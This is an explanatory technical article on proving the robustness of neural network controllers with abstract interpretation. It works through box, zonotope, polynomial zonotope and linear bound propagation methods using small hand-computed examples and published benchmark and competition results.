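# Verifying the robustness of neural network controllers by abstract interpretation, and how far the method scales

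## What it means to verify a neural network controller

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and returns a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers train the network, often to imitate a slower conventional controller, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. That is a problem where a wrong command can hurt someone, because a tiny change in a network's input sometimes causes a large change in its output. A controller that did well on every recorded drive may still give a bad command when the measurements differ slightly from the recorded ones.

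Verifying a neural network controller means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Abstract interpretation, one of the main techniques for producing these proofs, passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs.

### The controller as a function

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Most either compute a weighted sum of their inputs or apply an activation function such as the ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. The whole graph defines a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$ from n measurements to m outputs. The weights don't change after training, so f is fixed and one can prove theorems about it.

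Controllers differ greatly in their number of inputs, n, and most of what follows depends on n. State-feedback controllers read a handful of physical quantities. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark cruise controller with five inputs (set speed, desired time gap, own speed, distance to the lead car and relative speed) and one output, an acceleration command. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons. Another benchmark in the report, the aircraft collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, has three inputs and nine outputs. Each output scores one advisory to the pilot, such as "do not climb", and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

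Image-based controllers take pixels as input, and a colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a benchmark with this input size, the image classifier VGG-16 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition also includes a reduced version of a controller that taxis an aircraft by camera. An image generator replaces the camera, and the combined network has four inputs.

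### What there is to prove

For most neural networks, we cannot prove the ideal guarantee, that the controller always gives the right command, because nobody can write down what the right output is. Albarghouthi gives the examples of recognising cats and translating English into Hindi. The same is true of choosing a steering angle from a photograph of a road, where a network is used largely because there is no formula for the correct angle.

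Robustness can be checked without a reference answer because it compares the network's outputs with one another. A network is robust if a small disturbance of the input does not change the output much. Making this precise requires two choices.

One choice is the perturbation set, the set of all disturbed versions of an input that the proof must cover. The standard set is a box of radius ε around an input x:

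$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

Each input value may move up or down by at most the radius ε, independently of the others. The set of allowed inputs is a square for two inputs and a cube for three. For a camera image with brightness values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1/255 lets every pixel shift by one 8-bit brightness level. A state-feedback controller usually needs a separate radius for each input, because an error of one unit in distance is not comparable to an error of one unit in speed.

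The other choice is how much the output may change. For a continuous command, an engineer picks a tolerance δ, and the controller is locally robust at x if

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x).$$

Suppose the cruise controller answers some measurement x with an acceleration of −1.0, and δ is 0.2. Then every measurement in the box must produce a command between −1.2 and −0.8. For a discrete advisory there is no distance to measure, so the requirement is that the same advisory has the highest score everywhere in the box:

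$$\arg\max_i f_i(x') = \arg\max_i f_i(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x).$$

Both definitions fit a general pattern from *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the paper that brought abstract interpretation to realistic image networks. *AI2* defines a robustness property as a pair (X, C), where X is a set of inputs and C is a set of acceptable outputs. The network has the property if f(x') lies in C for every x' in X. For the continuous command, C is the interval from f(x) − δ to f(x) + δ.

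A proof of local robustness at x covers only the box around x, and it doesn't establish that f(x) is a sensible command. A controller that always commands full acceleration is perfectly robust, with δ equal to zero. Even a flawless collision avoidance system has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere, so the discrete property fails at inputs close to the switching point.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

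One way to check a robustness claim is to try many disturbed inputs. An input that produces an unacceptable command is a counterexample. It proves the claim false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. Random sampling is a weak way to find counterexamples, so researchers use adversarial attacks, which follow the network's gradients towards the inputs where the output is worst.

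If the attack finds no counterexample, the claim is still unproven, because the attack has tried only a few members of the set. The set is far too large to enumerate. For example, Gehr and colleagues take a small image of a handwritten digit with 84 bright pixels and allow each of them to become brighter. With pixel values stored as 64-bit numbers, this gives more than $10^{1154}$ different images.

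Testing a controller on a fine grid of inputs is not enough for a proof. A proof also needs a limit on how much the output can change between neighbouring grid points, and such a limit is itself a statement about all inputs. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten values per input, a controller with five inputs needs 100,000 test points, which is easy, but an image of the size that VGG-16 reads needs $10^{150528}$.

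A VNN-COMP benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image network, shows how many inputs can have neither a known counterexample nor a proof of robustness. It draws on a standard set of test images, but excludes those for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts found a counterexample and those for which a quick bounding method found a proof. Enough images remained to supply 100 undecided test cases for each of two networks.

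### Abstract interpretation

Cousot and Cousot (1977) introduced abstract interpretation as a common framework for static analysis, which means establishing facts about a program without running it. Suppose a program uses a variable i to look up an entry in a table whose rows are numbered 0 to 99. An analyser can prove the lookup is safe by showing that i always lies in that range, without working out every value i takes over every possible run. The range leaves out almost everything about i, including which of those values ever occur, but it is enough for the proof.

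The same reasoning carries over to a neural network, and it takes two ingredients. The first is an abstract domain, a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly and that stand for sets of values. Boxes are the simplest example: a box in n dimensions contains infinitely many points, but 2n numbers describe it. The other ingredient is an abstract transformer for each layer of the network, a rule that takes a shape before the layer and returns a shape containing every value that the layer could produce from it. In symbols, if T is the transformer for a layer g and S is a shape, then

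$$\{g(z) : z \in S\} \subseteq T(S).$$

The inclusion may be strict because a layer rarely maps a box onto another box. The abstract transformer therefore returns an over-approximation, a box that contains the true result along with some points that no input produces.

To analyse a whole controller, one starts with a shape that contains the perturbation set and applies each layer's transformer in turn. The resulting shape contains every command the controller can produce from inputs in that set. If this shape lies inside C, the property holds for every input in the perturbation set, including those nobody would think to test.

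Tsao (2024), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, works through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 2 and 3, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.8x_1 - 0.7x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The output is o = −max(0, h₁) + 0.4·max(0, h₂), and the task is to prove that o is never below 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ between −1.3 and 0.2 and h₂ between 1.6 and 2.7. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 0.2 and 1.6 to 2.7. The lowest output these ranges allow is −0.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.44, so the proof fails.

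Yet the property is true. The network's lowest possible output is 0.64, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The figure of 0.44 comes from combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂. The first requires x₁ = 2 and the second requires x₁ = 1, so no single input yields both. Boxes keep a separate range for each neuron and lose the relationship between their values. Tsao then proves the property with a domain that keeps more of that relationship.

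So a failed proof is not evidence of a fault in the controller. The computed set extends outside C, but the controller may never output any of the points that lie outside. Program analysts call this a false alarm. A more precise domain may remove it, but usually requires more computation per layer.

### Sound, exact, and the three verdicts

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. In *Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot gives debugging as an example of an unsound method, because it leaves out some executions. Abstract interpretation is sound as long as every transformer satisfies the inclusion above, because the final shape then contains every real output.

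A method is exact, or "complete" as the literature more often calls it, if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Cousot notes that no automatic tool for general computer programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish, because the underlying problem is undecidable. Exact verification is possible in principle for ReLU networks because they contain no open-ended loops and each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, which leaves a finite list of cases to check. The list can be extremely long, which can make exact methods very slow.

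In practice a verifier gives one of three verdicts on a property:

- **Proved**: every input in the perturbation set gives an acceptable output.
- **Refuted**: the tool has found a counterexample.
- **Unknown**: neither of these, because the over-approximation was too coarse or because time or memory ran out.

An exact method can also return "unknown" if the user stops it early, so exact and inexact tools differ less in a test with a time limit than their definitions imply. Abstract interpretation by itself mostly returns "proved" or "unknown", so many tools pair it with an attack or random simulation, which can refute the property.

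The scoring rules of VNN-COMP reflect how differently the field treats these outcomes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, which seems proportionate given that someone might rely on the proof. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample to see whether it violates the property. No comparably quick check exists for a claimed proof, so an unsound tool can go unnoticed on any property for which no competitor finds a counterexample.

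### One command, or a whole drive

Everything so far concerns a single evaluation of the network, which takes one measurement and returns one command. Researchers call a claim about a single evaluation an open-loop claim. Whether the car crashes depends on the closed loop of controller and vehicle, in which each command changes the vehicle's motion and therefore the next measurement.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives closed-loop claims a standard form, with a set of starting states, a time horizon, a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if every trajectory from the starting set reaches the goal within the horizon and none enters an unsafe state on the way. Some claims use only one half of this definition. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, the lead car suddenly brakes, and the claim is that for the next five seconds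 the gap never falls below a fixed minimum plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the car's current speed. The controller issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the claim covers about fifty consecutive evaluations, and it must hold for a range of starting positions and speeds.

A controller with an open-loop proof can still be unsafe in closed loop, like the one that always accelerates. Closed-loop analysis has also found a problem in a real aviation case. Small networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu are a long-standing open-loop benchmark, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports, from a closed-loop analysis, that a neural network version of an early prototype of that system is unsafe. Conversely, a safe controller may violate local robustness at some input, because one poor command lasts a tenth of a second and the controller can correct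 it after the next measurement.

Verifying the two kinds of claim involves some of the same methods. JuliaReach, one of the four tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare, uses abstract interpretation to bound the network's commands over a set of possible states, and a separate method to work out where those commands can take the vehicle. The resulting set of states is the input for the next control period, so any looseness in the bounds on the network adds extra states to that set, which the tool must track until the end of the horizon.

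## Pushing boxes and zonotopes through a network

The abstract domain affects how tightly a verifier can bound a controller's commands. The two simplest domains for neural networks are boxes and zonotopes. Unlike a box, a zonotope records how the neurons' values depend on one another, which takes more computation. The zonotope's bounds are not always tighter, even for a controller with only two inputs.

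### Boxes

A centre c and a radius r describe a box, so that neuron j has a value between $c_j - r_j$ and $c_j + r_j$. Suppose the next layer is affine, which means that it multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. The new centre is the layer's output at the old centre. As for the new radius, moving input j by $r_j$ moves output i by $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$ in one direction or the other, and in the worst case all of these movements add up. The transformer is therefore

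$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed.

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its transformer only has to look at the two ends of the interval:

$$[l, u] \mapsto [\max(0, l), \max(0, u)].$$

The same trick works for the activation functions tanh and sigmoid, which are S-shaped curves that also only increase.

Both rules give the exact range of each neuron if the layer's inputs fill the whole box, but after the first layer they usually don't. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) give a simple example of the problem in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts one range from the other and returns −2 to 2. Tsao's network lost precision in the same way, because its two hidden neurons depended on the same inputs. Because |W| has no negative entries,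 terms cannot cancel when the transformer computes a radius.

### A controller with two inputs

Consider a controller with two measurements, each between −1 and 1, and one command:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The command must never exceed 2.5, and we can check by hand that it doesn't. If both ReLUs are active, the command is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the command is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2. If neither is active, the command is zero. So the true range is 0 to 2.

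Box analysis bounds each of the two ReLU inputs, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, between −2 and 2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 4, so the proof fails by a wide margin.

The loss happens at the first step. The box for $(h_1, h_2)$ is a square with corners at ±2, but the values the network can produce fill only a diamond inside it, with half the area. The corner where both neurons equal 2 gives a command of 4. The network cannot reach that corner, because $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$, so $x_1$ would have to be 2, which is outside the input range.

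### Zonotopes

A zonotope can represent that diamond exactly. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, the columns of a matrix G. To reach a point of the zonotope, start at the centre and move along each generator by some amount between −1 and 1:

$$\{\,c + Ge \;:\; e_j \in [-1, 1] \text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

The numbers $e_j$ are the noise symbols. Each neuron in a layer has its own row of G, but all rows share the same noise symbols, so the zonotope preserves relationships between neurons. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn, or a line segment or point if it has too few generators.

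A box is a zonotope with one noise symbol for each dimension, so a zonotope can represent the usual perturbation set exactly. Converting a zonotope back to a box is also easy, because the range of neuron i is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. A verifier uses this formula to compute bounds at the end of the analysis.

Affine layers cause no loss at all. Substituting the zonotope into the layer gives

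$$W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e,$$

which is again a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators WG. Each choice of noise symbols leads to exactly the point that the layer would have computed. The matrix W keeps its signs here, so contributions can cancel.

Zonotopes are particularly useful when the requirement compares two outputs, as it does for a collision avoidance system that chooses an advisory by comparing scores. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with outputs $y_0 = 3e_0 + 2e_1 - 2$ and $y_1 = e_0 + 2e_1$, where $e_0$ and $e_1$ lie between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that $y_0$ never exceeds $y_1$. The outputs' separate ranges, −7 to 3 and −3 to 3, overlap, so they can't prove the requirement. But the difference $y_0 - y_1$ is $2e_0 - 2$, which is never positive. PyRAT, the verification tool they present, adds a final layer to the network to compute such differences before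 it computes bounds.

### Getting a zonotope past a ReLU

Zonotopes lose precision at the ReLU. If a neuron's lower bound l is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if its upper bound u is negative, the output is zero, so a zonotope can represent the result exactly in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The ReLU then bends the set at zero, and the result is generally not a zonotope.

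The standard solution comes from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier DeepZ. DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between l and u in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ, with λ chosen to minimize the area.

The derivation is short. For any slope between 0 and 1, the line y = λz runs below the ReLU and touches it at zero, so it serves as the lower side. The upper side is the same line raised by some height t. It has to clear the ReLU at both ends of the interval, where the ReLU equals 0 and u. This requires

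$$t \ge -\lambda l \quad\text{and}\quad t \ge (1 - \lambda)u.$$

The area is t(u − l), so we want the smallest possible t. The first requirement gets stricter as λ grows and the second gets looser, so the best slope is the one at which they agree:

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad t = \frac{-ul}{u - l}.$$

A zonotope describes this band by its middle line plus a deviation of up to t/2 either way, and the deviation needs a noise symbol of its own. If z is the neuron's expression before the ReLU, the expression afterwards is

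$$y = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}.$$

The transformer treats each neuron separately, and the work per neuron is proportional to the number of noise symbols.

Singh and colleagues handle sigmoid and tanh similarly. The parallelogram passes through the curve's two end points, and its slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those points. Because these functions are curved everywhere, every neuron needs a new noise symbol unless its input is constant. Any parallelogram that contains the whole curve is sound, so other slopes are possible. PyRAT, for example, uses the slope of the straight line between the end points.

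### The same controller with a zonotope

For the two-input controller, set $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. Then $h_1 = e_1 + e_2$ and $h_2 = e_1 - e_2$, which describes the diamond exactly. Both neurons have bounds −2 and 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5, and the outputs of the ReLUs are

$$y_1 = 0.5(e_1 + e_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_3, \qquad y_2 = 0.5(e_1 - e_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_4.$$

Adding them cancels $e_2$ and leaves

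$$f = 1 + e_1 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5e_4.$$

The range is −1 to 3. This still doesn't prove that the command stays at or below 2.5.

Boxes give 0 to 4, zonotopes give −1 to 3, and neither range contains the other. The zonotope's upper bound is tighter because it excludes the impossible corner where both neurons equal 2. Its lower bound is looser because the parallelogram includes negative values, which a ReLU never returns. The minimum-area rule allows these values because excluding them would require a larger parallelogram.

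One option is to run both analyses and intersect their ranges. Each range contains every possible command, so the intersection does too. Here it is 0 to 3, which is an improvement but still does not prove the property. PyRAT combines domains this way by default, running a box alongside its other domains because the box takes little compute and is exact for the ReLU step.

### What each domain costs

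Interval analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once with W for the centre and once with |W| for the radius. This is fast enough for engineers to also use interval bounds as a loss during training.

A zonotope takes more computation than a box because each layer has to process every generator as well as the centre. With m noise symbols, an affine layer takes about as much work as m + 1 ordinary runs of that layer. There is initially one noise symbol for each perturbed input, and each unstable ReLU adds another.

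The number of noise symbols stays manageable for a state-feedback controller. The benchmark cruise controller has five inputs and 100 neurons, so its zonotope can never have more than 105 noise symbols. By contrast, perturbing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image requires 150,528 noise symbols before the first layer is applied. At a layer as wide as the input, a generator matrix stored in full would contain about 22.7 billion numbers, or roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. The GPU used to run most of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026 has 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Ladner and colleagues.

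Verifiers can limit the growth in noise symbols by merging some of them. PyRAT, for example, can keep their number below a set maximum. The merged zonotope contains the original one, so the analysis remains sound, but it loses some of the relationships between variables that are the reason for using zonotopes.

### What AI2 and DeepZ proved in 2018

Gehr and colleagues ran the first large experiments with zonotopes on neural networks, using a system called AI2. They tested the brightening disturbances described earlier, in which only pixels with a brightness of at least 1 − δ vary, for a given bound δ. Such a set of images often needs far fewer noise symbols than one in which every pixel varies.

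AI2 used an older and clumsier method for the ReLU. It split the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, set the neuron to zero in the negative part, and joined the two parts into one zonotope. A piece of a zonotope usually isn't a zonotope, and neither is the union of two, so AI2 had to approximate both the split and the join, which could add unreachable points.

Even so, zonotopes had a large advantage over boxes. The team tested ten images, with six values of δ each, on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, where boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35. The team also tried general polyhedra, which are more precise than zonotopes, but the analysis took several days even on the smallest networks.

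A variant that tracked up to 64 zonotopes at once proved 45 of the 60 MNIST properties. Reluplex, an exact verifier of the time, proved none of them within an hour each, although it found counterexamples to some. AI2 also handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. AI2 took up to a minute and a half per property on the MNIST network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 one.

DeepZ followed later the same year. It allowed every pixel to change by up to ε, so its perturbation sets were full boxes. On a small MNIST network, Singh and colleagues found it much faster and more precise than AI2. It was exactly as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times as fast. The results for the largest networks on the first 100 test images of each dataset were as follows.

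| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Radius ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The first three rows are for the same network. As ε grows, more neurons become unstable and each adds a noise symbol, so the analysis gets slower and less likely to succeed.

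These figures are not a good guide to neural networks in general. MNIST is an easy dataset with plain backgrounds, and a radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 the radius was only one and a half steps, and DeepZ still proved just half of the properties. All of the networks in the table were also trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to verify with abstract interpretation.

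Training can greatly affect how much robustness AI2 can prove. For 20 images of digits, Gehr and colleagues measured how far AI2 could prove robustness along the direction of a standard adversarial attack. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.209 for the same architecture trained against a stronger version of the attack.

The 2018 results showed that a sound analysis of tens of thousands of neurons can finish in minutes. None of the networks analyzed is a controller, but this scale matters for controllers with cameras. Most state-feedback controllers are far smaller.

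### Zonotopes in current tools

Zonotopes are still widely used. Five of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, including PyRAT and CORA, use them for at least part of the analysis.

PyRAT, which CEA in France has developed since 2019, offers several extensions of the basic domain. One of them, the constrained zonotope, adds linear inequalities on the noise symbols. For each unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds two constraints missing from the parallelogram: the output is at least zero and at least as large as the input. In the two-input controller, this rules out negative commands but leaves the upper bound at 3. Bounds are also harder to compute, because a simple sum of absolute values no longer gives the tightest answer, so PyRAT solves a related maximisation problem by gradient ascent. Every candidate solution to that problem gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if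 the search stops early, though less precise.

Hybrid zonotopes also include noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. They represent a ReLU network exactly, but computing bounds from them requires solving an integer programming problem. Lemesle and colleagues report that this has so far worked only for small networks.

PyRAT has also contributed to an avionics design, through a collaboration with Airbus on the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. It checked, across the system's operating range, networks that compute with 8-bit integers. The resulting hybrid design uses the neural network wherever PyRAT has validated it and the original look-up tables everywhere else. This seems a sensible way to use an incomplete verifier, since an "unknown" result then increases memory use without reducing safety.

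CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, analyses networks both on their own and in closed loop. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes, it replaces an activation function with a straight line plus an interval that covers the error. This is a general form of the DeepZ rule. Its developers wrote the analysis almost entirely as matrix operations so that a GPU can process many zonotopes at once. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), a paper on CORA's method, approximates the bounds of constrained zonotopes because computing them exactly would take two linear programs per dimension, which GPUs handle badly.

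*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends the zonotope domain from robustness around one input to robustness across the input space. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to simultaneously train and verify a network that certifies that a physical system stays safe.

### Polynomial zonotopes

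An ordinary zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of outputs that a network can produce often isn't convex, so even the best zonotope may include many points that the network can't output. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the noise symbols, such as $e_1e_2$ or $e_1^2$, so they can have curved and concave sides.

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, built this domain into CORA. They approximate each unstable ReLU by a parabola and add an interval for the error. One of their formulas picks the parabola that touches zero at l and equals u at u:

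$$g(z) = u\left(\frac{z - l}{u - l}\right)^2.$$

In the two-input controller both parabolas are $(z + 2)^2/8$, and the ReLU lies at most 0.5 below each of them and never above. Adding the two neurons cancels the product $e_1e_2$, and the command becomes

$$f = 0.5 + e_1 + 0.25e_1^2 + 0.25e_2^2 + 0.25e_3 + 0.25e_4.$$

The square of a noise symbol lies between 0 and 1, so the command is at most 2.5. This bound exactly equals the allowed limit, which proves the requirement. The lower bound is −1, no better than with an ordinary zonotope.

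Using parabolas instead of straight lines makes the number of generators grow much faster. Squaring an expression with 100 generators produces all of their pairwise products, so a single layer can turn 100 generators into 5,150 before any simplification. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers of 50 neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore used parabolas only in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest. They also split the input set where necessary. The five cases they report took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds each, and some of these times were competitive with the fastest tools then available.

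For verifying a single evaluation of a network, the extra precision of polynomial zonotopes may not justify the extra computation. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes CORA's method as based mainly on polynomial zonotopes, but CORA's 2026 entry computes convex enclosures with ordinary zonotopes and relies on splitting the problem into smaller pieces. This suits a GPU well because it produces many pieces that each take little computation.

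The case for polynomial zonotopes is stronger in closed loop, which Kochdumper and colleagues call their main application. Physical systems also bend sets of states, so a convex shape becomes a poor fit even if the analysis of the network is tight. Because the set of commands and the set of states share noise symbols, the analysis keeps track of which command goes with which state. It doesn't have to assume that a vehicle far from the car ahead might brake as though it were close.

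## Carrying linear bounds back to the input

A zonotope encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which gave the two-input controller a lower bound of −1. Linear bound propagation lets the two lines have different slopes. It also works backward from the output to the input.

Two research groups published nearly the same method within a few months of each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. CROWN's successor, α,β-CROWN, won the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

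### Two lines for each neuron

For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, and two numbers l and u between which the neuron's value must lie. For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself. As with zonotopes, the bounds are also exact for a ReLU whose input z cannot change sign.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph:

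$$y \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

DeepZ uses the same upper line. No other straight line above the graph is lower anywhere on the interval.

The lower bound is a line through the origin,

$$y \ge \alpha z, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Any slope α in that range is valid, as it was for the lower side of DeepZ's parallelogram.

Two lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, would describe the ReLU better than one, but a verifier that kept both would have to consider every combination of them. If a later neuron adds up p unstable ReLUs with positive weights, there are $2^p$ ways to pick one lower line for each, which is over a trillion for 40 ReLUs. Singh and colleagues therefore allow only one lower line per ReLU.

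Both methods choose the slope that minimizes the area between the lower line and the chord, and only slopes 0 and 1 need to be compared. The area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so slope 0 gives the smaller area when the interval extends further below zero than above it.

CROWN also handles sigmoid and tanh, and controllers often end with a tanh to keep commands within fixed limits. Where the curve bends downwards over the whole interval, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is the chord. The reverse is true where it bends upwards. If the interval includes zero, each line starts at one end of the curve and touches it on the other side of zero, at a point found by binary search. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, these functions took only about 20% more time than ReLUs.

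### Substituting backwards

In the two-input controller, the command is $f = y_1 + y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the ReLU outputs for $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so both chords are 0.5h + 1. Replacing each output by its chord gives

$$f \le 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 2,$$

and replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ by their definitions gives

$$f \le x_1 + 2.$$

The other measurement cancels out, and since $x_1$ is at most 1, the command is at most 3. Using lower slopes of 0 gives a lower bound of 0 on the command.

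The previous section obtained the same range, 0 to 3, by intersecting a box and a zonotope, but here a single analysis produces it. The same calculation is the first half of a worked example in the DeepPoly paper. Substituting the numerical bounds on $y_1$ and $y_2$ directly would have given an upper bound of 4, the same as the box.

When a neuron has a negative weight, the two lines swap roles. To bound $d = y_1 - y_2$ from above, the verifier needs the largest $y_1$ and the smallest $y_2$, so it uses the chord for $y_1$ and the lower line for $y_2$. With a lower slope of 0, this gives

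$$d \le 0.5h_1 + 1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 2.$$

The second half of the DeepPoly example adds another layer, with the output

$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + 1.$$

The analysis has already shown that f is never negative, so ReLU(f) is f. The neuron with input d is unstable, with bounds −2 and 2, and its chord is 0.5d + 1. The first substitution gives

$$o \le f + 0.5d + 2 = 1.5y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 2.$$

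$y_2$ contributes +1 through f and −0.5 through d. The verifier adds these before selecting a line for $y_2$, and it uses the chord because the total is positive. Two more substitutions give $x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 4$, which is at most 5.5. Adding the two neurons' separate upper bounds would give 6, and the true maximum is 5.

For a network of any depth, the procedure repeats until only inputs are left. The result is a linear function $a \cdot x + b$ that is never below the output anywhere in the perturbation set. Its largest value on a box of radius ε around $x_0$ has a simple formula:

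$$a \cdot x_0 + b + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

No optimisation solver is needed. Zhang and colleagues give similar formulas for perturbation sets defined by other measures of distance, such as Euclidean distance.

CROWN allows different slopes above and below the ReLU, and it proved robustness at larger radii than Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, but took longer. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness. For a handwritten-digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius increased by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, and the average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. For a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the radius increased by 26%, from 0.0013 to 0.0017, and the time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. Even with CROWN, the CIFAR-10 radius is less than half of one 8-bit brightness step.

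### Letting gradient ascent choose the slopes

The area rule looks at one neuron at a time and ignores what the verifier is trying to prove. In the two-input controller it does not even settle the matter, because both intervals run from −2 to 2 and the two areas are equal. DeepPoly then chooses slope 0, while CROWN's published rule chooses slope 1, which gives

$$f \ge h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1 \ge -2.$$

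So two methods that differ only in how they break a tie return lower bounds of 0 and −2 for the same controller. A loose bound on a hidden neuron can also affect later layers. In the two-layer example, a lower bound of −2 on f would cause the neuron with input f to be treated as unstable, although f is never negative.

With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ left open, the lower bound on the command over the input box is

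$$-2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2).$$

Reducing both slopes from 1 raises the bound until it reaches 0. The bound is a function of the slopes, so ordinary deep learning software can compute its gradient and adjust the slopes automatically, step by step.

The best slope need not be 0 or 1. Suppose the requirement is that the command never falls below the first measurement, so that $f - x_1$ must never be negative. If both slopes equal α, the bound is

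$$f - x_1 \ge (2\alpha - 1)x_1 \ge -|2\alpha - 1|.$$

Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −1, so the proof fails. A slope of one half gives 0, which proves the requirement and is also the true minimum. The area rule cannot find this slope, but gradient ascent moves towards it from either side.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this procedure, now known as α-CROWN. The paper used it inside branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier cases, and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the current tool adjusts the slopes used to compute the bounds on hidden neurons as well as those used for the final bound.

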